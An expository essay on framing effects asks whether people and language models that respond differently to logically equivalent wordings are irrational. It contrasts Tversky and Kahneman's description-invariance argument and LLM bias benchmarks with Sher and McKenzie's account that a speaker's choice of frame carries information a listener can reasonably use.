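# Are language models that respond to framing irrational? The argument that wording carries information

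## Framing effects and the rule that wording should not matter

A framing effect is a difference in judgment or choice caused by how facts are worded rather than by the facts themselves. Suppose that 85 of every 100 patients who receive a new treatment for a dangerous disease are alive five years later. A doctor can report that 85% of patients survive at least five years, or that 15% die within five years. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) reports that people usually rate the treatment more highly when they read the survival figure than when they read the mortality figure. Language models often respond to wording as well. Many researchers treat such responses as a sign of irrationality, in people and in machines, but others think that conclusion is too hasty.

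The word "frame" has several meanings. *The Psychology of Framing* (Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) traces it through psychology, sociology, linguistics and early AI research, where it often meant a structure of background knowledge, such as what a person expects at a child's birthday party. The treatment example needs only a narrower sense, in which a frame is one of several wordings of the same facts.

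Two descriptions can state "the same facts" in the sense of being logically equivalent, which means that each entails the other. If 85% of patients survive for five years, then 15% do not, and vice versa. Description invariance is the rule that equivalent descriptions must lead to the same choice. If "equivalent" means logically equivalent, anyone who would accept a treatment on hearing the survival figure but refuse it on hearing the mortality figure breaks that rule. Sher and McKenzie note in *Framing Effects and Rationality* that researchers often leave "equivalent" undefined, and that those who define it usually mean logical equivalence.

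### Two kinds of framing

Levin, Schneider and Gaeth (1998), in *All Frames Are Not Created Equal*, created the typology that most later researchers use. The treatment example is a case of what they called attribute framing, in which a speaker describes one object by the positive or the negative side of a single proportion. People usually judge the object more favourably when the description is positive. For example, they like ground beef better when it is labelled "75% lean" than when it is labelled "25% fat".

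Describing the same outcomes as survival or mortality can also change which treatment people choose. *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) describes an experiment in which respondents chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Surgery killed 10 of every 100 patients during or soon after the operation, while radiation killed nobody during treatment, but more surgery patients were alive after five years. Radiation was the choice of 18% of respondents when the statistics were given as survivors and 44% when they were given as deaths. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians than among clinic patients.

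In risky-choice framing, a person chooses between a sure option and a gamble, with both described as gains or both as losses. The standard example is the disease problem, which Tversky and Kahneman gave to students in a classroom questionnaire (*The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, 1981). The students imagined that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and they chose between two programs to fight it. One group of 152 read the programs described in terms of lives saved, and another group of 155 read them described in terms of deaths.

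| Wording | Sure option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | Program A: "200 people will be saved" (72% chose it) | Program B: 1/3 probability of saving all 600, 2/3 probability of saving no one (28%) |
| Loss | Program C: "400 people will die" (22%) | Program D: 1/3 probability that nobody will die, 2/3 probability that 600 will (78%) |

If 200 of the 600 people live, 400 die, so Programs A and C have the same outcome, as do B and D. All four save 200 people on average. Yet large majorities chose the sure option under the gain wording and the gamble under the loss wording.

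Each student saw only one version, so the figures do not show that any individual gave contradictory answers. But the share choosing the sure option fell by 50 percentage points between the two versions. If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least half of the students would have answered differently had they read the other version. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

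Their explanation was prospect theory, which says that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some neutral level, and that each additional gain or loss matters less than the one before. If so, saving 200 people feels more than a third as good as saving 600, which makes the sure gain attractive. Likewise, 400 deaths feel more than two-thirds as bad as 600, so a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths seems better than a certain 400.

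Later experiments have complicated the textbook result. McKenzie and colleagues gave a slightly modified disease problem to people who read both versions, one after the other. Among those who passed a comprehension question, 71% chose the sure option under the gain wording and 55% under the loss wording. The wording clearly shifted choices, but most people still preferred the sure option under the loss wording, and only about 20% changed their answer between versions. The options are also described unevenly, since "200 people will be saved" leaves the other 400 unmentioned, while the description of the gamble covers both the good and the bad outcome. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, which covers 81 variants of the problem, reports that the usual pattern can grow, vanish or reverse depending on whether the options mention the positive side,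 the negative side or both. The evidence that wording affects risky choices is therefore much stronger than the evidence that loss wording in itself makes people gamble.

### A rule that theorists rarely write down

Decision theorists seldom list description invariance among the axioms of their theories. Tversky and Kahneman (1986) explain that the principle is "so basic that it is tacitly assumed" in the way theorists describe the options. The disease problem shows how this happens.

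Let *X* be the number of the 600 people who survive. Under Programs A and C, *X* is 200 with probability 1. Under B and D, *X* is 600 with probability 1/3 and 0 with probability 2/3. A theorist who represents options as random variables, which are lists of possible outcomes with their probabilities, therefore reduces the four programs to two before stating any axioms about preference. The theorist cannot then express a preference for A over C, because they are the same random variable.

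The consequence is easy to see in expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. A rational agent, on this theory, assigns each outcome *x* a utility *u*(*x*) and picks the option with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. Someone who strictly prefers A to B must have

*u*(200) > (1/3) *u*(600) + (2/3) *u*(0).

For someone who strictly prefers D to C, the inequality must be reversed. The theory allows either preference alone, since it lets people be cautious or bold when lives are at risk, but no single utility function can produce both.

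A theorist who wanted to state invariance as an explicit axiom would have to let people choose among descriptions and specify which descriptions count as the same. Tversky and Kahneman considered two descriptions equivalent if the decision maker, on reflection, would see them as describing the same problem. Sher and McKenzie propose a stricter test, information equivalence, which two frames pass only if the listener can learn nothing relevant to the decision from the speaker's choice between them.

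Theorists have been more willing to give up other rules than invariance. Some dropped the principle that people should ignore any state of the world in which all their options have the same outcome, and some dropped transitivity, the principle that a person who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Tversky and Kahneman note that these theorists dropped such rules to bring their theories closer to how people actually choose, but kept invariance.

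Rules of rational choice can also be defended with coherence arguments, which claim that an agent whose choices break certain consistency rules will accept a sure loss or a dominated outcome. An outcome is dominated if some available alternative is better in at least one state of the world and at least as good in every other. The best-known example is the "money pump", in which a person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A pays for a series of exchanges and ends up with the option they started with.

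### What speakers convey without stating it

In the formal theory, a description only specifies a list of outcomes, but in conversation people learn more from a sentence than its literal content. The philosopher H. P. Grice introduced the term "implicature" for something a speaker conveys without stating it. The listener works it out by assuming that the speaker is cooperative.

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* entry, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and she replies that she has to work. Her reply doesn't mention the party, but Alan understands that she is not going, because he assumes that her reply bears on his question and he knows that going to a party is not work. The inference is reasonable but not certain. Barb could have blocked it without contradicting herself by adding that she might be able to leave early.

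Implicatures matter for framing because they show that a listener can have good reason to infer more than a sentence entails. But the choice between "85% survive" and "15% die" may not be an implicature. A doctor might pick one phrase without meaning to convey anything by it, and a patient might still learn something from the choice.

### How to test a language model for framing

Experimenters can test language models with the same kinds of problem. The basic method is to write pairs of prompts that differ only in the frame and submit each prompt in a separate conversation, so that one can't affect the answer to the other. Because a model can give different answers to an identical prompt, researchers collect many answers for each frame and compare how often each option is chosen.

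Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, used four scenarios modelled on the disease problem, each with 600 units of something at risk. In their original set, the disease outbreak appeared only in gain wording and a storm only in loss wording, so a difference between frames might have come from the topic. They therefore added a version of each scenario in the opposite wording. They ran every prompt 30 times, which gave 120 answers per frame, and randomised whether the safe option came first or second. They also wrote paraphrases that kept the frame but changed the sentences, to check how far a result depended on particular words.

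Chandramouli and Gernand measured the framing effect as the percentage of safe choices under gain wording minus the percentage under loss wording. When given only the scenario, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, chose the safe option in 100% of gain-worded runs and 59% of loss-worded runs, a gap of 41 points. They counted a model as swayed if the gap was at least 10 points and its 95% confidence interval excluded zero. They counted it as within the threshold if the whole interval lay between minus 10 and plus 10 points, and called the remaining cases inconclusive. The 10-point threshold is a convention, and a smaller gap can still be real.

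Other tests look at whether framing changes the advice a model gives. For *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal claims. They stated the chance of a good outcome either directly, as in "80% chance of success", or through its complement, as in "20% chance of not succeeding". The model had to say whether it recommended an action, answering "yes", "no" or "uncertain", and rate the action's risk from 1 to 5. The researchers could then count how often the recommendation changed with the frame and measure how far the risk rating moved.

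In part of the study, they also ran each prompt three times to measure how often a model's recommendation changed when the wording stayed the same. If a model changes its recommendation in 10% of repeats of an identical prompt, a 12% rate of change between frames is weak evidence of a framing effect, but a 40% rate would be hard to attribute to chance.

A model's choices alone can also hide a framing effect. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) describes a test of a decision model called Jev, which returns probabilities for the options along with its choice. In an edited version of a gain-loss problem, Jev picked the certain option in all 1,000 runs, regardless of the frame or the order of the answers. Yet the loss frame lowered the probability it gave to the risky option by about 11 points on average, the opposite of the usual human pattern. In the original version, Jev took the gamble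 only under the loss frame and only when the gamble was listed first, in 15 of 250 runs, so an experimenter who always listed the certain option first would have missed this.

### What a gap between frames might mean

A large gap in a well-run test shows that the wording made a difference, but not why. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, give two explanations of the ground beef example. The traditional one is that "lean" has more pleasant associations than "fat", and these associations bias the judgment. The other is that a speaker who says "25% fat" implies that beef typically has less fat than this, so a listener who rates the beef lower is making sensible use of a hint. McKenzie and colleagues add a possibility that requires neither bias nor inference. A person may have no settled ranking of two options, so choosing one under the first frame and the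 other under the second need not be a mistake.

Chandramouli and Gernand caution that language models' training data may include famous problems such as the disease problem, so a model could reproduce the published human pattern without weighing the options or considering who wrote the prompt. For both people and models, the dispute is over whether answering differently under different frames shows unstable preferences, a reasonable inference about the speaker, or neither.

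## The case that frame-sensitive choices are incoherent

Tversky and Kahneman did not think it irrational to prefer a sure thing, or to prefer a gamble. People are presumably "entitled to their own values", as Kahneman and Tversky wrote in *Choices, Values, and Frames* (1984). They objected to preferences that change with the wording. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The two versions of the problem offer the same options, and only the descriptions differ.
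2. A rational agent ranks options, not descriptions of options.
3. Therefore, anyone who chooses one option under the first description and the other option under the second has made at least one wrong choice.

A choice is "wrong" here if it is worse by the chooser's own values. The argument gives no way to tell which of the two choices is wrong.

In 1986 Tversky and Kahneman gave a stark example of this conflict, taken from the economist Thomas Schelling. A tax table can treat the childless family as the norm and give parents an exemption, or treat the family with two children as the norm and charge childless families a premium. Schelling's students rejected a larger exemption for rich parents than for poor parents, but they favoured a larger premium for the childless rich than for the childless poor. Yet the exemption and the premium are two names for the difference between the tax bills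 of families with and without children. No tax table can satisfy both judgments, so the students had to give one up.

Tversky and Kahneman traced such conflicts to people's failure to correct for how a choice is worded. A white circle seen from a sharp angle in dim light still looks round and white, because the visual system corrects for the angle and the light. But people don't restate "400 people will die" as "200 people will live" before deciding, so they respond to the wording. Tversky and Kahneman called invariance "normatively indispensable" and concluded that no single theory can both describe how people choose and prescribe how they should, because framing effects are too common for a descriptive theory to leave out and a prescriptive theory has to forbid them.

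### Finding an error without knowing the right answer

In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman compared framing to a journey through a mountain range. If one of two peaks looks taller from one viewpoint and shorter from another, the traveller knows without measuring either peak that at least one impression is false.

Much of the argument's appeal to researchers is that they can check whether two answers match without knowing which option a participant ought to choose. That depends on what the participant cares about, which an experimenter rarely knows. In the disease problem, to say which option is right, the experimenter would have to decide how much risk a government should take with people's lives. As McKenzie and colleagues point out, a consistency test seems to let researchers show that a choice is bad without knowing which choices are good. Tversky and Kahneman had made a related observation about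 the theory of rational choice as a whole, which they thought had adopted consistency as its only criterion to avoid having to justify values.

Tversky and Kahneman recognised that the comparison with mountains is imperfect, because choices have no objective standard like a mountain's true height. This concerned them more, since a person who discovers a conflict between two preferences often has no way to decide which one to drop. But the lack of a standard could equally be a reason to doubt the comparison. The traveller can infer an error only because one peak really is taller or the two are level, and it is less clear that one of two public health programs must really be better for a given chooser.

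Tversky and Kahneman were also more cautious in 1981 than in 1986. In the earlier paper they wrote that reversals of preference are not "necessarily irrational", because the effort of looking for other ways to frame a problem may not be worthwhile. They added that a frame can affect how an outcome feels. A person may mind a change for the worse less if they see it as something given up for a benefit rather than as a plain loss. The two descriptions then lead to different experiences, so the options may not be the same. By 1986 they wrote that the violations of invariance they had documented could not be defended on normative grounds.

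### How model benchmarks use the argument

Researchers who test language models are in a similar position. They usually don't know what a model's preferences are, or whether it has any, so a test that requires no answer key is convenient.

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 models for 30 biases, with 1,000 pairs of prompts for each bias. Every prompt asked the model to act as a manager. In the framing test, the model read a percentage and used a seven-point scale to rate what the percentage described. One prompt in each pair gave a value in positive terms, and the other gave the complement in negative terms. For example, a manager might read either that a supplier delivers 80% of orders on time or that it delivers 20% late.

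In its simplest form, the study's score is the difference between the two ratings divided by the larger one. A model that gives a 5 under the positive frame and a 3 under the negative frame scores 0.4. The 20 models averaged 0.41 on framing, one of the highest scores for any bias in the study. A program that picked answers at random scored 0.01, because its differences went in both directions and cancelled out. The models' ratings therefore leaned consistently towards the positive frame, which noise can't explain. A low score isn't always a good sign. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model from Meta, scored only 0.10 on framing but failed to pick an answer in a third of the tests across all biases.

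Malberg and colleagues classified the difference in ratings as bias because the two descriptions are "essentially identical". This is Tversky and Kahneman's argument, applied to ratings instead of choices. The experiment shows that the models responded to the frame, but the claim that they should not have depends on this argument.

For a larger study, *The Bias is in the Details* (2025), Knipper, Knipper and colleagues worked with psychologists to write 220 scenarios covering eight biases, and collected more than 2.8 million responses from 45 models. Averaged over all eight biases, the share of biased answers ranged from 17.8% for the most resistant model to 57.3% for the least. The range was much wider for framing alone. OpenAI's o4-mini gave the biased answer to about 6% of the framing prompts, and Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, to about 87%.

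Across all the models, 53% of answers to the least detailed framing prompts were biased, compared with 44% to 49% for more detailed ones. Models trained to reason step by step gave fewer biased answers than others of similar size. QwQ-32B gave biased answers 18% of the time, compared with 40% for Qwen2.5-32B. Knipper and colleagues did not find comparable gains from reasoning for the other biases. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are not estimates for current models.

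An answer that counts as biased may also be wrong by simple arithmetic. In an example from Knipper and colleagues, a patient has to choose between two equally qualified surgeons, one with an 11% mortality rate and the other with an 83% success rate. If "success" means that the patient survives, the first surgeon succeeds 89% of the time, so picking the second is a mistake whether or not the incoherence argument holds. Step-by-step reasoning may have helped because working out the missing percentage shows which surgeon is better. The same calculation would not necessarily change a model's ratings in Malberg and colleagues' test, because a model could correctly convert 80% on time to 20% late and still treat the choice of words as a hint.

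Some researchers treat framing effects as irrational by definition. In their survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) define cognitive biases as "systematic deviations from rational judgment" and include framing effects among them because logically equivalent prompts can lead to different results. They class these biases as "fundamental" reasoning failures and attribute them to human errors in the training text, the models' architecture, and training on ratings from people who are themselves biased. Their suggested remedies include curating the training data, changing the training process and filtering the output. These remedies are sensible if every framing effect is a failure, but they could make a model worse at understanding people if some framing effects are reasonable responses to what a speaker's words suggest.

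### Are the options really the same?

McKenzie and colleagues discuss two objections to the premise that the two versions of the disease problem offer the same options. David Mandel argued in 2014 that people naturally read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200 people will be saved". If they also read "400 people will die" as "at least 400 people will die", the sure option really is more attractive under the gain wording. Bart Geurts pointed out in 2011 that the two phrases are not interchangeable within a longer sentence. "It's good that 200 people will be saved" does not mean the same as "It's good that 400 people will die".

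McKenzie and colleagues don't find either objection very strong, although they too reject the charge of irrationality. They doubt that a difference in meaning matters if both wordings give the listener the same relevant information. They also think the "at least" reading is implausible for sums of money, but gambles for money produce a similar pattern. In an experiment Tversky and Kahneman reported in 1986, one group imagined being $300 richer and chose between a sure gain of $100 and an even chance of gaining $200 or nothing. Another group imagined being $500 richer and chose between a sure loss of $100 and an even chance of losing $200 or nothing. Both groups were choosing between being $400 richer for certain and an even chance of being $300 or $500 richer. Yet 72% of the first group took the sure option, compared with 36% of the second.

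Kahneman avoided the dispute by letting the decision maker judge whether two problems are the same, so theorists don't have to decide which descriptions are "truly equivalent". He and Tversky had done the same in 1986, and in a preface from 2000, which McKenzie and colleagues quote, he called this a "lenient form of invariance". Someone who considers both versions, sees no difference that would justify different choices, and still chooses differently is incoherent by their own standard.

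To apply this lenient version, we need to know what people think of their own answers. It also fits the model benchmarks poorly, because Malberg and colleagues compared two separate answers, and the score does not depend on whether the model would have considered the difference justified if shown both prompts together.

### Do people want to be consistent?

Kahneman and Tversky believed that people who respond to framing want their choices to be consistent. In their 1984 account, respondents who learned that their answers conflicted were usually puzzled. Even after rereading the problems, they wanted to play safe in the "lives saved" version and gamble in the "lives lost" version, but they also wanted their two answers to agree. Kahneman repeated the claim in a 2002 autobiographical essay for the Nobel Prize, writing that people who are susceptible to framing effects wish their minds could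 avoid them.

The evidence for this was informal. In 1986 Tversky and Kahneman said only that they had discussed the problem with respondents "on several occasions" and that many had expressed such wishes. McKenzie and colleagues note that Tversky and Kahneman never reported how many people they asked or what share saw the difference as an error.

McKenzie and colleagues report a 1993 study in which Deborah Frisch gave both versions of the disease problem to the same people and asked those who had answered them differently whether the two versions should be treated alike. In her first experiment 69% said yes, and in her second 47% did. So a large share of the people who showed the effect considered it an error, as Kahneman and Tversky would have expected, but 31% in the first experiment and 53% in the second did not.

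McKenzie and colleagues briefly describe three of their own experiments, not yet published in full, which tested whether people would accept description invariance after hearing the case for it. Paul Slovic and Tversky had suggested in 1974 that if a principle is rational, people who understand it better should be more willing to accept it.

The first experiment was about a patient deciding whether to have a new treatment. Her doctor could say either that 80% of patients are cured or that 20% remain sick, and a pie chart showed participants that the two statements were equivalent. Participants then judged whether letting the doctor's wording influence her would be a mistake or in the patient's best interest. Before answering, they read an argument for invariance, an argument that the wording may convey the doctor's attitude, both, or neither. Just over half thought the wording should influence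 the patient, and the arguments made no significant difference.

In the second experiment, participants rated how lean or fatty some ground beef was compared with other ground beef on the market, once when it was described as "85% lean" and once when it was described as "15% fat". 45% of them gave different ratings. The experimenters then showed participants both descriptions side by side, told them that only the framing differed, and let them revise their answers. Only 15% did so, mostly to make the two ratings equal. Even if all of them were among the 45% who had given different ratings, two-thirds of that group left their ratings unchanged.

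The same participants used an 11-point scale with a midpoint of 6 to rate how reasonable it is to judge the beef differently under the two descriptions. They rated it again after reading the arguments on both sides.

| Participants | Before the arguments | After the arguments |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4.7 | 5.4 |
| Gave different ratings to the beef | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Gave the same rating to the beef | 3.3 | 4.4 |

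Participants who had shown the framing effect considered it slightly reasonable, while those who had not shown it considered it unreasonable. Reading the arguments moved both groups a little further from invariance, and only 2% of participants changed their ratings of the beef.

The third experiment used the modified disease problem described earlier. After choosing under both wordings, participants rated how reasonable it was to respond differently, from −3 to 3. The average rating was 0.4 overall, 1.3 among those who had changed their choice and 0.1 among the rest. This time, the argument against invariance was that people can reasonably look at a hard problem from more than one perspective, with no mention of what a speaker's words might convey. Again, the arguments had almost no effect. Only 53% of participants passed the comprehension question about the arguments, so the figures may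 not hold for people who found the arguments hard to follow.

These results are evidence against the claim that people generally want to obey invariance, but they don't show that people reject it. The average rating for the beef was on the unreasonable side of the scale even after the arguments, and the average for the disease problem was close to neutral. People who have just given two different answers may also defend them to avoid admitting a mistake. The first experiment avoids that problem because participants judged a hypothetical patient, but it drew attention to a doctor who had chosen the words. In the other two, everyone read both arguments, and their effects could have cancelled out. McKenzie and colleagues warn that the results may depend on how they phrased the arguments, and note that Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck got rather different results in 2022 with another method.

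The findings most weaken the argument based on Kahneman's lenient rule, because a person who considers both versions and still thinks that different answers are reasonable does not violate that rule. They weaken the original argument less, because a principle of rationality could be correct even if many people don't accept it.

### What the argument requires

The conclusion that at least one choice is wrong depends on two assumptions, whatever one thinks of invariance. McKenzie and colleagues point out that both usually go unstated.

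**One of the options must be the best for the chooser.** Expected utility theory nearly guarantees this through transitivity and a second axiom, completeness. Completeness means that for any options *a* and *b*, the agent prefers *a*, prefers *b* or is exactly indifferent between them. An indifferent agent could choose either option without error, but a slight improvement to one option ends the indifference. Someone indifferent between two jobs, for example, would prefer either one if it paid a dollar more. One of two complicated options will therefore almost always be better for the chooser.

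The disease problem is an awkward example of incoherence, because Tversky and Kahneman designed its options to save the same number of people on average. Someone who cared only about that average would be indifferent, and could pick the sure option under one wording and the gamble under the other without making a mistake. Surgery and radiation, in the treatment problem, were not designed to have equal average outcomes.

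The case for incoherence holds only if the change in wording gives the chooser no relevant information. The chooser then has the same evidence under both wordings, so the same option is best under both. If the chooser picks different options, at least one of the choices is wrong.

The conclusion does not follow if either condition fails. A person with incomplete preferences may face two options, neither of which is better, and a person who learns something from the wording may have good reason to choose differently. For a rating test such as Malberg and colleagues', the corresponding conditions are that each item has a single correct rating and that the wording gives the model no evidence about what that rating is. Either condition can fail even when the two prompts are logically equivalent.

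## The case that a choice of wording is evidence

When one patient hears that 85% of people survive a treatment and another hears that 15% die, the case for incoherence assumes that they have the same evidence. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argued that they may not, because each patient also knows which words the doctor chose. If the doctor's choice between logically equivalent frames depends on something relevant to the decision, the patient can learn from it, which Sher and McKenzie call information leakage.

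### Knowing a fact and hearing someone say it

One might object that logically equivalent statements should have the same effect on a decision. If A and B are equivalent, anyone who knows one can deduce the other and everything that follows from it, so both statements support the same conclusions.

Sher and McKenzie accept that A and B support the same conclusions. This would settle whether responding to framing is irrational if an experimenter could give participants the knowledge that A and nothing else. But participants know A only because someone said "A", so they also know that the speaker said "A", which is not equivalent to the speaker having said "B". A patient who hears that 15% die can work out that 85% survive, but cannot conclude that the doctor said "85% survive".

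The difference wouldn't matter if speakers picked their words at random. Any statement can be worded in endless equivalent ways. Sher and McKenzie give the example of a cup that is "1/4 full", "3/4 empty" or "twice as full as a 1/8-full cup". Most people would be surprised to hear the last unless a 1/8-full cup had already come up. What speakers say depends on what they know and how they feel about the thing they are describing, whether or not they notice this. A listener with a rough sense of how people choose their words can therefore infer something about the circumstances from the words.

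### The result for two frames

Let C be a background fact that bears on the decision, for example that a treatment's death rate is higher than usual. The speaker will say either "A" or "B", and is more likely to say "A" if C is true than if it is false:

P("A" | C) > P("A" | not-C)

The vertical bar means "given". Sher and McKenzie show that it follows that

P(C | "A") > P(C | "B")

In other words, C is more probable for a listener who has heard "A" than for one who has heard "B".

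The proof uses Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. It is simplest with odds, meaning the probability that C is true divided by the probability that it is false. The listener multiplies the earlier odds by a ratio that compares how likely the words are in each case:

- After "A", the odds are the earlier odds × P("A" | C) / P("A" | not-C).
- After "B", the odds are the earlier odds × P("B" | C) / P("B" | not-C).

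The ratio for "A" is greater than 1 by assumption. Because the speaker says either "A" or "B", anything that makes "A" more likely makes "B" less likely, so the ratio for "B" is less than 1. Hearing "A" therefore raises the listener's probability of C, and hearing "B" lowers it, unless the listener was already certain about C. The argument extends to more than two frames.

Frames that leak such a fact are not information equivalent in Sher and McKenzie's sense. Their revised version of description invariance requires identical decisions only when descriptions are information equivalent. In their view, the version that refers to logical equivalence "has no standing as a normative principle".

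Under the revised rule, a researcher can no longer show by arithmetic alone that a framing effect is irrational. The researcher also has to know how doctors talk.

The revised rule, taken strictly, may rarely apply, since almost any choice of words presumably leaks some information. Sher and McKenzie consider whether this information might be irrelevant to the listener's decision, or too slight to explain large shifts in preference. If so, logical equivalence would be a safe substitute in practice, even if it is the wrong standard in theory. They reject this possibility for attribute framing, partly because of an experiment with dice.

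### The dice experiment

Participants rolled a die six times and then described the result. Some had a die with five black sides and one white, and others had a die with five white sides and one black. The reference point was the number of black rolls they would expect, about five with the mostly black die and about one with the mostly white die.

Sher and McKenzie had secretly weighted the dice so that some fell most often on the minority colour and others on the majority colour. This presumably produced a wider range of results than fair dice would have. They predicted that, whenever black came up between one and five times, participants would be more likely to mention the black rolls if black was the minority colour. Even one black roll is as many as expected from a mostly white die, and three is a lot, whereas three is surprisingly few from a mostly black die.

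The results matched the prediction. When black and white each came up three times, 83% of participants with a mostly white die said that it "came up black three out of six times", or words to that effect, compared with 36% of those with a mostly black die.

Now imagine a listener who can't see the die and thinks at first that black is equally likely to be the minority or the majority colour. The numbers alone don't help, because an even split is just as surprising on one die as on the other. But the speaker's choice of colour does:

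P(black is the minority | "black") = 0.83 / (0.83 + 0.36) ≈ 70%

P(black is the minority | "white") = 0.17 / (0.17 + 0.64) ≈ 21%

The even starting odds cancel out of both calculations. With other starting points, the same speakers would move the listener by different amounts:

| Probability that black is the minority, before hearing the description | After "black" | After "white" |
|---|---|---|
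| 10% | 20% | 3% |
| 50% | 70% | 21% |
| 90% | 95% | 71% |

A listener who starts at 50% learns more from "white" than from "black". Participants seem to have had a mild preference for mentioning black whichever die they had, so "white" was the less expected word. Wording is still evidence when speakers have such a preference, as long as the circumstances also affect how often they use each word.

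These percentages apply to an ideal listener who knows how often speakers use each description. The participants in this experiment acted only as speakers, but other experiments suggest that real listeners draw similar inferences. The experiment also doesn't explain why anyone should prefer a treatment when the doctor mentions survival, because the color black is no better than white.

### Why a positive frame can justify a higher rating

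One explanation is that the frame reveals a reference point. Suppose doctors tend to mention deaths when a treatment kills more people than usual. A patient who hears "15% die" then has some reason to think that the usual death rate is below 15%, and that other treatments may therefore be better. A patient who hears "85% survive" has some reason to think the opposite. Both patients believe the same thing about the treatment itself. Fisher (2020) explains in *Meaning and framing* that the frames change what the listener compares it with.

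Wording that signals how a figure compares with the usual level justifies a different rating only if that comparison matters. A coach choosing between basketball players wants to know whether making 40% of shots is better than average, because other players are available. A patient with a fatal disease and only one possible treatment has much less use for the death rates of treatments for other diseases. Listeners also learn nothing new from the reference point if they already know the usual level. *Framing Effects and Context in Language Comprehension* (Fisher, 2020) discusses a study in which people who knew more about basketball responded less to the framing of a player's record.

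The other explanation is that the choice of frame implies a recommendation. A doctor who thinks well of a treatment may be more likely to mention the people it saves. The doctor may have seen that patients recover quickly or have mild side effects, which the survival rate doesn't measure. A patient who picks up on the doctor's attitude therefore has a reason to rate the treatment more highly, even if they already know the usual survival rate.

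Sher and McKenzie suggest that both kinds of leakage occur because people mention what stands out to them. An attribute can stand out because it is unusually common, but also because it is dramatic or important. They suspect, for example, that people are more likely to quote a football team's win rate if its victories are thrilling and its defeats routine. They admit this idea is vague, since they have no general theory of what makes something stand out.

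Fisher doubts that implicit recommendations are needed as a separate explanation. Reference points, unlike implicit recommendations, can explain framing effects in which neither description is more positive, such as inferences about whether a half-full glass used to be empty. They can also explain many cases in which one description is positive, since a listener may first infer that a player made more shots than usual and then conclude that the speaker thinks well of the player. But Sher and McKenzie found that people were more likely to mention a research team's successes if they had read that the team was impressive, even though its success rate was the same as a poor team's. If wording conveys reference points and recommendations separately, telling listeners the usual level should stop them from inferring a reference point but not a recommendation.

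A speaker's attitude is also poor evidence if the speaker is only trying to persuade. A shop that labels all its beef by the percentage of lean meat to increase sales will use the same words for lean and fatty beef. The ratio in Bayes' theorem is then 1, so a customer who knows the shop's policy should ignore the choice of label. Caamaño-Alegre (2021), in *On glasses half full or half empty*, notes that such a label is perfectly rational for the producer, but she treats the deliberate use of framing effects in marketing as a strategy of deception. Customers who don't know the policy may be misled by an inference that works well elsewhere.

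### Is leakage a kind of implicature?

In one of Fisher's examples, someone says loudly that a friend will play basketball tonight. Listeners might infer that the friend is tall and that the speaker has a loud voice, but the speaker wasn't communicating either. Information leakage requires only this sort of connection between what people say and the circumstances in which they say it. An implicature, as philosophers usually understand Grice, also requires the speaker to intend the listener to grasp something and the listener to be able to recognise that intention.

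Sher and McKenzie deliberately left this issue open in 2006. In a footnote that Fisher quotes, they wrote that their analysis "makes no assumptions about the existence of Gricean norms" or about any intention to inform.

Fisher examines whether reference-point information could count as an implicature anyway. According to Grice, a speaker implicates something only if the listener presumes that the speaker is being cooperative and can keep that presumption only by attributing some further belief to the speaker. The speaker must also think that the listener can work this out. Scholars disagree about whether Grice required the speaker to intend the listener to do so. Fisher reports a case from the philosopher Jennifer Saul in which a professor likes a job candidate but thinks they are a terrible philosopher. The professor writes a long, accurate and irrelevant reference, hoping that the hiring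 committee won't infer this, even though it could.

Some uses of frames easily meet Grice's conditions for implicature. Someone might ask why Federico wasn't recruited to a basketball team and be told, "He missed 60% of his shots last season." This answers the question only if 60% is a lot of shots to miss, so the listener has to infer that the speaker believes it is. The speaker could cancel the implicature by adding that 60% is quite a low figure but the coach happened to see every miss.

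The half-full glass is harder to explain. In an experiment by McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson, participants read that Mary had left a glass in her kitchen and returned to find that its contents had changed. She described it as "half full" or "half empty", and participants judged whether it had been empty or full before. Fisher allows that they might have looked for a hint in her words, since the description was otherwise useless for answering the question. But they couldn't have worked out what the hint was just by assuming that Mary's remark was relevant. Her remark would have been just as relevant if, by convention, "half empty" suggested that the glass had been empty before.

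In a later experiment, Sher and McKenzie gave each participant a full cup and an empty cup, and asked them to pour water from one to the other and set "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup" at the edge of the desk. Either cup would do, so participants didn't need to look for a hint in the wording. They were still more likely to choose the cup that had started out full if the experimenter had asked for a half-empty one. Participants in follow-up versions were asked what this part of the experiment was for, and they didn't know. The participants' behaviour fits leakage, but Grice's ordinary rules about relevance and informativeness give no reason to think that the experimenter was implying anything.

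Fisher's solution is to add a rule to Grice's list, adapted from one that Grice proposed in later work: "Facilitate in your form of expression the appropriate response." If speakers tend to say "half empty" when a glass has become emptier, and listeners tacitly know this, a cooperative speaker will avoid the phrase when it would mislead. The reference point then counts as an implicature that arises from the speaker's wording.

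Fisher also argues that "half empty" should be stronger evidence than "half full". "Full" is the more neutral word, since people normally ask how full a glass is rather than how empty. A speaker who says "half empty" has passed over the easier phrase, presumably for a reason. Similarly, in the dice experiment, the less expected colour was the better clue.

On Fisher's account, a speaker can be at fault for a misleading frame. A doctor who says "15% die" about an unusually safe treatment tells the truth but breaks a rule of cooperative conversation. If the wording merely leaks information, the patient still draws a false conclusion, but the doctor may have broken no rule. The listener reasons in much the same way on either account, because Fisher's rule helps only those who already know how speakers tend to use the words. The case that framing effects are rational therefore doesn't depend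 on whether she is right about implicature.
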